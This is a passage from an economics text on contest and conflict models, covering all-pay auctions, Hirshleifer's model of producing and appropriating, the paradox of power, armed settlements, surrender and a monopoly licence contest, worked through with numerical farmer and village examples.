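Her bids depend only on his valuation. If the prize became worth 200 to her, she would still spread her bids evenly between 0 and 50, but he would bid zero three-quarters of the time, and total spending would fall from 37.5 to 31.25. A third player who valued the prize at less than 50 would never bid. Hillman and Riley use this deterrence to explain why few groups take part in political contests and why they spend so little compared with what is at stake.

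### Wasted effort and the wrong winner

If the stronger player received the prize and nobody bid, total surplus would be 100. In the contest it averages 50, assuming that nobody receives the bids as income. The players' effort accounts for 37.5 of the loss. The other 12.5, which economists call misallocation, arises because a quarter of the time the prize goes to the weaker player, who values it 50 less.

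D includes only effort. When the players value the prize differently, D depends on whose valuation the effort is divided by. Using the higher valuation gives 0.375, and using the lower would give 0.75. The table uses the higher valuation, which is always the stronger player's 100.

| Value to weaker player | Average bids (stronger, weaker) | D | Weaker player wins | Loss from misallocation | Total loss |
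|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50, 50 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 75 | 37.5, 28.1 | 0.66 | 37.5% | 9.4 | 75 |
| 50 | 25, 12.5 | 0.38 | 25% | 12.5 | 50 |
| 25 | 12.5, 3.1 | 0.16 | 12.5% | 9.4 | 25 |
| 10 | 5, 0.5 | 0.06 | 5% | 4.5 | 10 |

The total loss always equals the weaker player's valuation, because the stronger player gains 100 minus that valuation and the weaker player gains nothing. Effort accounts for all of this loss when the players are equal, but only a little over half of it when they are very unequal.

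Baye and colleagues apply this to a consumer group that opposes a firm's bid for a monopoly. Suppose that the monopoly would earn a profit of 50 and that its high prices would also prevent trades worth 50 to consumers. The consumers then stand to lose 100 and the firm to gain 50, as in the example. When the firm wins, the misallocation is the loss from prevented trades, the only loss that early estimates of the cost of monopoly counted. The two sides spend an average of 37.5 on lobbying, and adding this to the expected misallocation brings the expected loss to 50, which equals the monopoly profit.

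If a second firm also lobbies for the monopoly, and both firms bid identically, total spending falls slightly, to 36.2. But one firm or the other now wins nearly 28% of the time, so the loss from misallocation rises to 13.8 and the total loss is still 50. D has fallen even though society is no better off. If part of the spending is only a transfer to the regulator, the second firm makes society worse off, because misallocation then has more weight in the total loss.

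Misallocation also complicates the comparison with the lottery contest. With valuations of 100 and 50 and m = 1, the players spend only 33.3, but the weaker one wins a third of the time, so the total loss is again 50. The two contests have equal losses only when one valuation is twice the other. If the weaker player's valuation is 75, the loss is about 54 in the lottery contest and 75 in the all-pay auction. If it is 25, the loss is 35 in the lottery contest and 25 in the all-pay auction, because the lottery so often gives the prize to the weaker player.

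### Why lopsided contests look peaceful

In an all-pay auction between two players, D is highest when they are equal and approaches zero as one falls behind. In the last row of the table, where D is 0.06, the weaker player bids zero nine times out of ten. Someone who saw only so little spending might think that the two had settled their dispute or had little to fight over.

A player can also be weaker because effort costs him more, even if he values the prize as much as his rival does. Baye and colleagues point out that a low valuation and a high cost of effort lead to the same bids. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both players, but each unit of effort costs one of them ten times as much, perhaps because he has no lawyers or connections of his own. The bids are the same as in the last row, but his average bid of 0.5 now costs him 5, so D is 0.1. He wins one contest in twenty, which causes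 no misallocation because both players value the prize equally.

If legal aid reduced his costs to match his rival's, he would win half the time, and D would rise from 0.1 to 1. More surplus would be wasted, with the expected loss rising from 10 to 100. His average gain would still be zero, because his extra wins would cost him as much as they brought in. But the players were no less opposed before the aid, when D was low because their power was unequal.

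## Hirshleifer's model of producing and appropriating

In Hirshleifer's model the players produce the prize themselves, using the same resources they fight with, whereas in Tullock contests and all-pay auctions the prize comes from outside the contest. The two farmers who raid each other's harvest are a simple case. The full model lets the farmers differ in wealth and skill and gives an exact value for the appropriation share S.

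### Four equations

Wittenberg, in *To Prey or Not to Prey?*, sets the model out in four steps. Each player i has resources Rᵢ, such as hours of labour, and divides them between productive work yᵢ and taking xᵢ:

Rᵢ = yᵢ + xᵢ.

An hour of work yields aᵢ units of output, which is the player's productivity, and everything the two produce goes into a common pool Y:

Y = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂.

Tullock's formula turns the effort spent on taking into shares of the pool:

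p₁ = x₁ᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ).

Finally, each player's income is a share of what there is:

Iᵢ = pᵢ · Y.

As before, p can also be the chance of winning the whole pool.

If one player spends nothing on taking and the other spends anything, the first gets nothing, even if she grew the entire harvest. Wittenberg concludes that taking in this sense need not be illegitimate, and he prefers to call it "claiming". People claim when they register a title deed, file a patent or go to court, and an owner who never does so is likely to lose out to someone who does. The variable x therefore combines guarding with grabbing, which later models separate.

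Wittenberg also treats m as a property of a society. A strong belief in equality lowers it, because people divide output fairly evenly whatever anyone claims. Better weapons raise it, and so do granaries, because wealth is easier to seize when people can store and move it. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that seventeenth-century warfare, with its large armies and artillery, had a higher m than the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

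### How much the players take

Suppose player 1 moves one more unit of resources from work to taking. Her share of the pool rises by m·p₁·p₂/x₁, which is worth that amount times Y. The pool shrinks by a₁, but she bears only the fraction p₁ of the loss. She stops when the gain and the cost are equal:

m · p₁ · p₂ · Y / x₁ = p₁ · a₁.

Cancelling p₁ and doing the same for player 2 gives

a₁x₁ = m · p₂ · Y and a₂x₂ = m · p₁ · Y.

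The left-hand sides are the output that each player gives up by taking. Since the two shares add up to 1, the players together give up m · Y, or m times the output they have left. It follows that

Y = (a₁R₁ + a₂R₂) / (m + 1).

The numerator is what they would produce if neither took anything from the other. They therefore lose a fraction m/(m+1) of this potential output, however rich or productive each is, provided that both still do some productive work.

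If the players are identical, each gets half the pool and spends the fraction m/(m+1) of her resources on taking, so S is also m/(m+1). The table shows the result for two farmers who each have 100 hours and grow a kilo an hour.

| m | S | Hours of taking by each | Total harvest | Income of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 33.3% | 33.3 | 133.3 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

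This equilibrium exists for any m, but two players in Tullock's contest must randomise once m exceeds 2. A farmer who stays out of the fighting loses her harvest, whereas Tullock's players can stay out without loss. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, describe the resources in this kind of model as locked into the contest, with no safe haven. S can therefore rise towards 1 as m increases, and is 90% at m = 9.

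Wittenberg compares the game to a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can choose any degree of cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did. The comparison is not exact, because a farmer whose neighbour only raids still does best to grow some grain. If both only raided, there would be no grain to divide.

### A prize that shrinks

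Each hour a farmer spends raiding reduces the amount of grain there is to capture. Suppose instead that the farmers competed under Tullock's rules for a fixed prize of 200 kilos. Each would spend 25 when m = ½, 50 when m = 1 and 100 when m = 2. When they grow the prize themselves, they spend 33.3, 50 and 66.7 respectively.

Taking requires a smaller sacrifice than effort does in Tullock's contest, because a farmer who leaves her field bears only half of the resulting loss and her neighbour bears the rest. But the more the two of them take, the less there is to win. These effects cancel out exactly at m = 1. The first is stronger in less decisive contests, and the second in more decisive ones.

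The shrinking prize also makes rent dissipation ambiguous. If we divide the farmers' total effort by the harvest they share, D equals m, so D is 2 when m = 2. In a contest for a fixed prize, a D of 2 would mean the players had seriously miscalculated, but here both farmers have chosen correctly. If we divide by the 200 kilos they could have grown, D equals S. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, writes that "overdissipation" always occurs when players produce what they fight over, but he means only that they would do better as a group if they never fought.

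Hausken also compares what happens when more players join. With a fixed prize, a newcomer is just one more rival, so each player spends less. In the production model a newcomer also brings resources of his own, which gives the others more to take. With n identical players, each spends the fraction

m(n−1) / (1 + m(n−1))

of her resources on taking. If m = 1, ten farmers with 100 hours each spend 90 of them raiding. Together they harvest 100 kilos, which is no more than two of them would harvest, or one farmer living alone.

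### The paradox of power

Suppose that one farmer has 120 hours and the other 80, with m = 1 and a kilo of grain per hour as before. In equilibrium, both spend 50 hours on taking, even though the richer farmer has more hours to use. She works for 70 hours and the poorer one for 30, so the harvest is 100 kilos. Each gets 50 kilos, so the richer farmer ends up no further ahead.

The richer farmer doesn't arm more because she would end up with less. If she spent 60 hours on taking, her share would rise to 55%, but the harvest would fall to 90 kilos and she would get 49.1 instead of 50. The same is true for her neighbour, because they compete for the same harvest and each hour diverted from the field reduces it by one kilo, whoever diverts it. The farmers' resources therefore affect the decision only through their total.

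Hirshleifer named this result in *The Paradox of Power* (1991). He argued that poorer contenders have good reason to fight harder, so they devote a larger fraction of their resources to conflict. In the example, the poorer farmer spends 62.5% of his hours on taking and the richer one 42%. Hirshleifer offered the paradox as an explanation of, among other things, why political systems redistribute income from the rich to the poor.

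The poorer farmer gains only relative to his neighbour. If both farmers' property were secure, he would have 80 kilos and she would have 120. Because they fight, each has 50, so he loses 30 kilos and she loses 70.

### When the richer side stays ahead

Complete equality requires the poorer player to be able to match the richer one's effort. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that he can if his resources are more than m/(m+2) of hers. The threshold is a fifth when m = ½, a third when m = 1 and half when m = 2.

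Suppose the farmers have 160 and 40 hours and m = 1, so the poorer one is below the threshold. He spends all 40 hours on taking, and the richer farmer spends about 49. The harvest is about 111 kilos, of which she gets 61 and he gets 49. Her advantage shrinks from four to one in hours to about five to four in harvest. Hirshleifer called this narrowing the weak form of the paradox and full equality the strong form.

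In this case the poorer farmer also ends up with more than the 40 kilos he could have grown by himself, so he would refuse a truce in which each farmer kept their own harvest. Both would still gain from a truce in which she gave him tribute, for instance one that left him with 60 of the 200 kilos they could grow and her with 140.

A sufficiently decisive contest can reverse the paradox. The next table returns to the farmers with 120 and 80 hours.

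| m | Hours of taking (richer, poorer) | Harvest | Income (richer, poorer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 50 | 100 | 50, 50 |
| 4 | 80, 80 | 40 | 20, 20 |
| 10 | 88, 80 | 32 | 23, 9 |

At m = 4 the poorer farmer reaches the point where he spends all his hours on fighting. Beyond that, his neighbour can spend more hours on it than he can, and a small lead in effort brings a large lead in income. Once m exceeds about 6.2, her income is more than one and a half times his, so fighting has increased the original inequality. As Hirshleifer wrote, the richer side gains on the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough. But even then both sides are much poorer than they would have been at peace.

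The strong form can also fail at low m if the players need each other's work. So far, each hour in the field has added one kilo, whatever the other farmer did. Suppose instead that one farmer ploughs and the other reaps, and that the harvest is 2√(y₁y₂), which for a given total of hours is largest when the two kinds of work are balanced. With 120 and 80 hours and m = 1, the richer farmer now spends 56 hours on taking and the poorer one 42. They harvest about 98 kilos, of which she gets 56 and he gets 42. She spends more time on taking because she has more labour in the field, so moving an hour of it to taking reduces the harvest less than if he did the same.

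Skaperdas notes that the strong form also fails when the players dislike risk, and that greater resources then bring greater power under a wide range of conditions. The exact equality in the first example therefore depends on assuming that the two farmers' work simply adds up and that both care only about their average income. The weak form holds more widely, as the example of ploughing and reaping shows.

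Extreme inequality reduces the total amount of taking. If the farmers have 190 and 10 hours and m = 1, the poorer one again spends all his hours on taking, but the richer one needs only 35 hours to hold most of the harvest. S falls from 50% to 22%. Wittenberg finds that predation is lowest where institutions make claims ineffective, and where claims work well but one side is too weak to make many, so a low S could reflect either fair institutions or severe repression. He suggests that this may help to explain why crime and corruption are so common in societies emerging from authoritarian rule. Apartheid South Africa, for instance, restricted black South Africans' access to guns and the legal claims they could make to property.

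### Unequal productivity

Suppose next that each farmer has 12 hours, but one grows 4 kilos an hour and the other grows 1. If neither took anything, they would harvest 48 and 12 kilos, or 60 in total. With m = 1, the equilibrium conditions give a harvest of 60/2 = 30 kilos. Dividing one condition by the other gives the ratio of their efforts:

x₂/x₁ = (a₁/a₂)^(1/(m+1)) = √4 = 2.

The less productive farmer therefore spends twice as much effort as his neighbour and gets two-thirds of the harvest. The conditions give efforts of 10 hours for him and 5 for her. He receives 20 of the 30 kilos although he grows only 2, which leaves 10 for the neighbour who grows the other 28.

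She arms less because her time is worth more in the field. The pool loses 4 kilos for each hour she spends taking, but only 1 for each hour he does. Economists would say he has a comparative advantage in fighting, since he gives up less to do it. Skaperdas sees a historical parallel in the tribal federations of Central Asia, which were poor but good at war and repeatedly conquered richer settled states. He notes that Ibn Khaldun built a theory of history on cycles in which conquerors grow civilised and soft until new warriors conquer them.

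Skaperdas warns against taking the result literally, because the more productive side can be the more powerful one in versions of the model with more general production functions. Even so, a player who becomes more productive still strongly tends to end up with a smaller share than before.

This weakens the incentive to improve. If both farmers grew 1 kilo an hour, each would spend 6 hours on taking and earn 6 kilos. If one of them then learned to grow 4 kilos an hour, her income would rise by 4 kilos and her neighbour's by 14. She would refuse to give up 5 kilos for the new method, even though it would raise their combined harvest by 18. Skaperdas cites work by Gonzalez in which the incentive is so weak that, under some conditions, people would reject a superior technology even if it were free.

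In this example, S also differs from the share of surplus lost. The farmers spend 15 of their 24 hours on taking, so S is 62.5%, but they lose only 50% of their potential harvest because the less productive farmer does most of the taking. If we valued each hour at the grain it would have yielded, the taking would use up 5 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 30 of the 60 kilos, and S would also be 50%.

S can also understate the loss. If the more productive farmer had 6 hours and the other had 24, she would spend 4 hours on taking and he would spend 8. S would be 40%, although they would again lose half of their potential harvest of 48 kilos. To compare conflict between groups with different skills, an observer would therefore need to know what each hour of effort could have produced, not just the number of soldiers, lawyers or hours.

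### The model in the laboratory

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 subjects. As Lacomba and colleagues describe the design, subjects divided their resources between a common pool and conflict, then shared the pool in proportion to what they had spent on conflict. Durham and colleagues varied how effective that spending was. They also compared subjects who kept the same partner with subjects who got a random partner each round, and followed their choices through round 16.

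They wanted to know whether subjects would play the Nash equilibrium or cooperate to earn more as a group. For the farmers with 120 and 80 hours and m = 1, the equilibrium gives a harvest of 100 kilos, while cooperation could bring it close to 200. The results overwhelmingly favoured the Nash prediction. When subjects did cooperate, it was mostly by spending somewhat less on conflict than the equilibrium amount. In lottery contests for a fixed prize, by contrast, subjects usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts.

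The shift was greater among fixed partners, and greater in the sixteenth round than over the whole experiment. Partners also tended to depart from the equilibrium in the same direction. Durham and colleagues thought these patterns were consistent with subjects learning to cooperate, but stressed that non-cooperative behaviour dominated the results. Lacomba and colleagues conclude that the experiment broadly supports the model's qualitative predictions, including those about the paradox of power, and offers little evidence of lasting peace between repeated partners.

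They suspected that the design made peace difficult. Even if neither subject spent anything on conflict, their output went into a common pool instead of staying with whoever produced it. The winner also couldn't show restraint, because the division was automatic.

In Lacomba and colleagues' version, two players start with equal endowments and keep them if neither spends anything on conflict. Otherwise a lottery with m = 1 picks a winner, who decides how much of the loser's output to take. In equilibrium, players who care only about money spend half their endowment on conflict and take all of the loser's output if they win. The subjects played ten rounds with changing partners and ten with the same partner. Lacomba and colleagues also ran variants in which the loser could destroy output before the winner got it.

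Repeated play with the same partner now reduced conflict considerably, because some pairs stopped fighting, often after fighting hard at first. To stop, players had to leave themselves open to attack and pass up chances to take from a partner they had beaten. Among players who didn't meet repeatedly, letting the loser destroy output could also reduce spending on conflict, because it made winning less valuable. In both cases the amount of conflict depended on what players could do after the fight, which the original four equations leave out.

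### When anarchy can last

So far the players have fought over output and begun with resources that nobody could take. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995), they fight over the resources themselves. Hirshleifer defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He regards it as a spontaneous order rather than chaos, since the contestants can settle into a stable balance of producing and fighting. The paper, reprinted as Hirshleifer (2009), begins with examples that include gang warfare in Chicago during Prohibition, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and territorial animals.

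Anarchy of this kind lasts only under two conditions. The first is that extra fighting effort must bring strongly diminishing returns, which means a low m. Land won in one round can support more fighters in the next, so an advantage may grow. Suppose two groups begin with equal land, but one always devotes twice as large a fraction of its resources to fighting. If m = ½, the more aggressive group will hold 1.41 times as much land as the other after one round, then 1.68 times, then 1.83 times, approaching 2. If m = 1, the ratio is 2, then 4, then 8, and the other group eventually has nothing. When the groups fought only over output, by contrast, they could reach a stable equilibrium even at m = 2.

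The second condition is that incomes must stay above the minimum each side needs to survive. Suppose two identical groups each choose what fraction of their resources to spend on fighting, taking into account how that choice affects the land they will eventually hold. In equilibrium, each spends a fraction m/(2−m), which is a third when m = ½, 82% when m = 0.9, and approaches 100% as m approaches 1. If each group's land could yield 100 kilos without fighting, and each group needs 40 to survive, incomes fall below 40 once m exceeds 0.75. The arrangement then fails even though neither group has gained an advantage over the other.

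Hirshleifer argues that anarchy may then dissolve into amorphy, his term for a formless state without stable holdings, or give way to a more organised system such as hierarchy. In the second case, open fighting could decline because one side has won, and S might fall sharply, as it did when one farmer had nearly all the resources.

Fighting over resources also changes the value of moving first. Wittenberg reports that Hirshleifer was surprised to find that when the contest was over output, it made no difference whether one side committed itself before the other. When the contest is over resources, the side that moves first does less well than the side that follows.

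Hirshleifer treats each side as a single decision-maker, but each member of an army or a gang would prefer that someone else did the fighting. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, adds this problem to the model and finds, contrary to Hirshleifer, that production and fighting can coexist stably even when m is above 1 and each member needs a high income. Greater decisiveness gradually makes the balance easier to upset, but the balance does not suddenly collapse at any threshold.

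## Armed peace, surrender and defence

If conflict is measured by effort, two neighbours who arm heavily but never fight may be in as much conflict as two neighbours at war, even though they are at peace in the ordinary sense. Many people would also question the results of this definition when one side surrenders, when people guard what they own, and when fighting keeps people from more harmful work.

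### Why a settlement needs weapons

Garfinkel and Skaperdas divide a dispute into two stages. Both sides first choose how much to arm, then negotiate over what they have produced. If the talks fail, the sides fight, and the winner takes whatever the fighting hasn't destroyed.

Both sides usually have good reasons to settle. Fighting is destructive, and most people prefer a certain half to an even chance of everything or nothing. A settlement can also leave each side with a more useful mix of resources than a war would. The winner of a war over territory may end up with more land than its people can farm, while refugees crowd onto the loser's remaining land.

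But without a court to enforce the agreement, they can't settle unarmed. Suppose the two farmers have 100 hours each, m = 1, and a fight would destroy 40% of the harvest. If neither has armed, they could agree to take 100 kilos each. But a farmer who had quietly spent one hour on weapons would be certain to win a fight and would get 60% of the 199-kilo harvest, or about 119 kilos, so she would refuse an equal split.

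How much the farmers arm depends on how they expect to divide the harvest. If they divide it according to each side's chance of winning a fight, each spends 50 hours on weapons, the same as if they expected to fight. They still gain by settling, because they keep the grain that a fight would have destroyed.

Another rule gives each farmer what she would expect to get by fighting, plus half of what they save by not fighting. If her chance of winning is p, her share of the harvest is

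0.6p + 0.2,

so weapons now influence the division of only 60% of the harvest. When both farmers spend x hours on weapons, one more hour raises a farmer's chance of winning by 1/(4x). It also reduces the harvest by a kilo, of which she bears half. She stops arming when

0.6 · (200 − 2x) / (4x) = ½,

which gives x = 37.5. In general, if a fraction φ of the harvest would survive a fight, each side spends φm/(1 + φm) of the average resources per side on weapons.

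| Outcome | Hours of arming by each | S | Kilos left to eat | Kilos for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War that destroys 40% | 50 | 50% | 60 | 30 on average |
| Settlement by chance of winning | 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Settlement that splits the savings | 37.5 | 37.5% | 125 | 62.5 |
| The same, if war would destroy 80% | 16.7 | 16.7% | 166.7 | 83.3 |

The first two rows have the same S, although the farmers at war have much less to eat, because S doesn't count what fighting destroys. Most of the loss in this example comes from arming, which uses up 100 of the 200 kilos the farmers would have without weapons. Fighting destroys another 40. In many real wars, destruction would be the larger part of the loss. The last row has the lowest S because a war would be so destructive that threatening one brings little advantage.

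Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that Anbarci and colleagues compared three bargaining rules in a setting where the sides need a mix of resources. The sides armed more under rules that gave more weight to what each would get by fighting, but their relative bargaining positions stayed the same. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms against making threats could leave both sides better off even where nobody can enforce the norms.

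Sides can also arm more when the disputed resource is worth more. In another of their models, two sides divide a resource such as oil according to their weapons, then combine it with labour to make goods. Suppose output is √(oil × labour), there are 100 units of oil, and each side has 100 units of labour. Without foreign trade, each side spends a third of its labour on weapons and produces 57.7 units of goods. If the sides can trade at a world oil price 50% above the domestic one, each spends half its labour on weapons and ends up with 53 units, because the extra arming reduces output by more than trade adds. Garfinkel and Skaperdas offer this as one explanation of why many countries rich in natural resources have grown slowly.

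### How a longer future can lead to war

Caring about the future can make rivals more likely to fight, because a victory may remove the threat of war for good, while a settlement has to be renewed under that threat. But it can also help keep the peace when the same rivals meet indefinitely, because they have more to lose if peace breaks down and each keeps its arms low for fear of retaliation.

Suppose two sides contest 100 units of a resource this year and another 100 next year, with m = 1. A war this year would eliminate the loser and destroy 15% of the resource in both years. Once the sides have armed equally, war gives each an even chance of 85 units this year and 85 next year, worth 85 on average. If they settle, each gets 50 this year and another 50 next year, but has to spend 21.25 on weapons next year, for a total of 78.75. Both therefore prefer war, even though neither has misjudged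 the other's strength or intentions. If they valued next year's income half as much as this year's, war would be worth 63.8 and settlement 64.4, so they would settle.

Write λ for the weight each side gives to next year. War is then the better choice when

φ > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2).

With m = 1 and equal weight on both years, the sides fight whenever war would destroy less than a fifth of the resource. Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that the loser disappears, but they argue that in more general models defeat need only leave the loser much weaker. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023) add that war prevents the two sides from trading, which gives them a reason to settle.

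In the second year after a war, the winner spends nothing on weapons, while two sides that settled still spend a good deal. Someone who measured conflict only by that year's spending would therefore miss the war and find conflict between the sides that had settled.

The timing of the measurement also matters for peaceful rivals. Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) studies states whose weapons accumulate from one period to the next. In one type of equilibrium, two equal states build up their arms until neither would gain from a sudden further build-up. After that they need only maintain what they have, so their yearly spending falls when their stock of weapons is largest.

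### Surrender

Neither surrender nor mutual disarmament can be an equilibrium under Tullock's formula, because even the smallest effort wins everything against a side that makes none. A winner who met no resistance would therefore cut its effort almost to zero, and the rival would then gain by resisting.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which only the difference between the two efforts matters:

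p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[k(x₂ − x₁)]).

Here exp is the exponential function, and k measures decisiveness, as m does in Tullock's formula. If k = 0.04, a lead of 25 units gives a 73% chance of winning, whether the efforts are 25 and 0 or 125 and 100. Under Tullock's formula with m = 1, the chance would be 100% in the first case and 56% in the second.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited fights on an open battlefield between well-informed sides whose weapons never lose their effect. He preferred the difference formula where the losers have places to hide and the victors are tired, distracted or poorly informed. Even an unopposed conqueror has to find the spoils and carry them off, so those who surrender usually keep something. Under the difference formula, extra effort is also most valuable when the two sides are equal. Hirshleifer pointed to T. N. Dupuy's curves for Allied and German forces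 in the Second World War, which are generally steepest near equality.

With this formula, peace can be an equilibrium. An extra unit of effort raises a player's chance of winning by about k·p₁·p₂. If neither player has spent anything, both chances are ½, so the first unit is worth kV/4. It costs 1, so it isn't worth spending if

V ≤ 4/k.

Further units add even less, because the curve flattens once a player is ahead. When k = 0.04, the limit is 100, so two players competing for a prize of 100 spend nothing and get 50 each. Under Tullock's formula with m = 1, they would spend a total of 50.

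Surrender can occur when the players value the prize differently. Hirshleifer's example has k = 0.04, with the prize worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. An extra unit of effort never adds more than k/4, or one percentage point, to the weaker side's share. That is worth at most 1 to it, so spending nothing is always a best choice, whatever its rival does. The stronger side keeps spending until

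400 · 0.04 · p₁ · p₂ = 1.

The product of the shares must therefore be 1/16, which gives shares of 93.3% and 6.7%. The stronger side needs a lead of 65.8 units to reach this split. Its rival spends nothing, so this is also the total effort. The stronger side gains 307.4 after its costs, and the weaker side gains 6.7.

D is only 0.16 if we divide by the stronger side's valuation, and S is 3.3% if each side has resources worth 1,000, yet one side has taken nearly everything. Under Tullock's formula with m = 1, the stronger side would have spent about the same, 64 units, and the weaker side would have spent 16 to keep a fifth of the prize. That resistance would have raised the measured conflict, although the weaker side would have lost less of the prize.

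Surrender of this kind requires unequal stakes. If both sides value the prize at more than 4/k and their valuations are close, neither surrenders with certainty, and at least one of them chooses its effort at random.

When threats cost the stronger side less to make, the gap between what it spends and what it takes widens further. Suppose each unit of effort costs it a tenth as much as before. It then builds a lead of about 127 units at a cost of 12.7 and takes 99.4% of the prize. Its spending has fallen by four-fifths, while its share has risen. Similarly, an armed robber can take a wallet in ten seconds with very little effort because the threat works so well.

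Economists can answer that the robber's loot is a transfer, and that they set out to measure the resources conflict uses up, which would include the cost of the gun. But a gang can use one gun to collect from a hundred shops, so the cost per victim is very small. A measure of taking therefore also has to record how much changes hands.

### Attack and defence

In the basic production model, effort spent on taking also protects a player's own output. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares*, instead distinguish offensive weapons from fortifications. They focus on what they call a nonaggressive equilibrium, in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and everyone's property is fully secure.

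Suppose each farmer first spends some hours building a fence and then decides whether to raid. A raider who spends g hours attacking a fence that took h hours to build gets a fraction g/(g + 4h) of the grain behind it. If the raid and the fence take equal time, the owner keeps 80% of the grain.

If each farmer spends 20 hours on a fence and 80 in the field, the first hour of raiding would bring in just under a kilo of grain. The raider would lose a kilo of her own harvest by spending that hour away from her field, so neither farmer raids. If a farmer spent only 10 hours on her fence, she would have 90 kilos behind it, and a raider's first hour would bring in 2.2 kilos. Each farmer therefore builds the 20-hour fence, and together they harvest 160 kilos.

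S is 20% if we count defence as appropriation. If we leave defence out, S is zero, as it would be if theft were impossible. Now suppose raiding is twice as effective, so that a raider gets g/(g + 2h). Each farmer then needs a fence that takes 33 hours, and the harvest falls to 133 kilos. S rises to 33% with defence included but stays at zero without it.

This is the economists' best reason for counting the fence, since its builder would have spent those hours growing grain if there were no raiders. The objection is that a single total combines the fence-builder's effort with the raider's. If one farmer spends 30 hours guarding and the other spends 10 raiding, S is 20% if defence is counted and 5% if it isn't, and most of the higher figure is the victim's effort. Reporting attack and defence separately would avoid this, but the same soldiers can often do both.

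Fortifications can also help rivals to keep a settlement. In a paper on territorial disputes, Grossman asks why states usually fortify the borders they agree on. In his account, a peaceful settlement requires that each state expect to do better than it would by going to war, and that its promise not to attack be credible. Fortifications strong enough to make an attack unprofitable make a neighbour's promise credible, because the neighbour has no reason to break it.

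In the farmers' example, a greater advantage for attack makes both farmers poorer. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) challenges the view that this is true in general. Trager builds on a model by Fearon of two states with no authority above them, and argues that a greater advantage for attack can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions. If so, states that have to spend more on defence are not necessarily worse off overall.

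People can also protect themselves by producing things that nobody can steal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider two goods, one that needs both sides' work and can be seized, and an inferior one that each side can make and keep by itself. Suppose an hour yields one kilo of the better crop or 0.6 kilos of the poorer one. With m = 1, the better crop would leave each farmer with 50 kilos after arming. So each grows the poorer crop, gets 60 kilos and buys no weapons. S is zero whether or not we count defence, yet each farmer could have had 100 kilos if the better crop had been secure.

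### When fighting does some good

In all these examples, an hour spent producing adds something useful. *Continuing Conflict* (Maxwell and Reuveny, 2004) instead studies two groups that fight over a renewable resource, such as a forest or fishery, which production can damage. It finds that a small amount of fighting raises social welfare when production damages the resource.

Suppose two villages fish the same lake and each has 100 hours a season. An hour's fishing brings in a kilo when the lake is full, but heavy fishing leaves fewer fish to breed. If the villages fish for a total of E hours every season, the catch eventually settles at

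E · (1 − E/250).

If both villages spend all their time fishing, they badly deplete the lake and catch 40 kilos a season between them. If each instead spends 10 hours fighting over the fishing grounds, their combined fishing time falls to 180 hours and the catch rises to 50.4 kilos. S has risen from zero to 10%, and both villages have more to eat. The catch peaks at 62.5 kilos when each village fights for 37.5 hours, and any more fighting reduces it.

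The example leaves out any harm from the fighting. If the fighting also destroyed slightly more than a fifth of the catch, the gain from 10 hours each would disappear. In an earlier model from Maxwell and Reuveny's *Resource Scarcity and Conflict* (1998), scarcity sets off conflict, which protects the resource from people but also kills some of them. In *Resource Scarcity and Conflict in Developing Countries* (2000), they find that deaths and reduced harvesting may both speed the return to peace, although the fighting also damages the resource. A quicker recovery is a doubtful gain for the people involved when it depends partly on a higher death rate.

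The economists reply that the villages benefit from fishing less, and that fighting helps only because it keeps them off the lake. If they agreed to fish for 62.5 hours each, they would have the largest possible catch and 37.5 hours each to spend as they liked. On this view, S correctly measures the time they waste on fighting, but whether they are better off also depends on what they would otherwise have done with that time.

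Some of the fishing could also count as appropriation. When the villages fish for 200 hours, an extra hour brings the village that fishes it about 0.2 kilos this season but eventually lowers the total catch by about 0.6 kilos a season. Every hour beyond 125 changes who gets the fish without adding to the catch. If we count those hours as appropriation, S is 37.5% whether nobody fights or each village fights for 10 hours, because the fighting replaces an equal amount of harmful fishing. This removes the apparent rise in conflict, but only an observer who knew how quickly the fish breed could classify the hours this way.

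## Two sellers competing on price or for a monopoly licence

When the two villages fought over their lake, only the villagers gained or lost. Rivalry between sellers also affects buyers, and can affect them more than it affects the sellers.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price at which buyers will take a total quantity Q is

P = 12 − Q.

At a price of 6, buyers take 6 units. The keenest buyer would have paid almost 12 and the least keen only 6, so buyers gain 3 per unit on average, or 18 in total. If the sellers earn 36 from these sales, total surplus is 54.

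### One market, five outcomes

A monopolist earns P(12 − P), which reaches its maximum of 36 at a price of 6. Total surplus is then the 54 just described. It could have been 72, because six more units would have been worth 18 to buyers and cost nothing to make. Early studies of monopoly measured this kind of loss, which comes from the trades that a monopoly prevents.

In Cournot competition, the two sellers each choose a quantity and the market sets the price. If the rival brings q₂ units, a seller who brings q₁ earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest at q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. Each therefore brings 4 units, the price is 4, and together they earn 32. Buyers also gain 32, so total surplus is 64.

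If the sellers instead set prices and all buyers go to the cheaper seller, each seller gains by slightly undercutting any rival price above zero. The price falls to zero, the cost of making the product. The sellers earn nothing, and buyers take 12 units and gain 72.

Now suppose the government licenses only one of the two sellers. The licence is worth the monopoly profit of 36. In a Tullock contest with m = 1, each seller spends 9 trying to win it, and in an all-pay auction they spend 36 between them on average. The money goes into hearings and paperwork that nobody else values. The winner then charges a price of 6.

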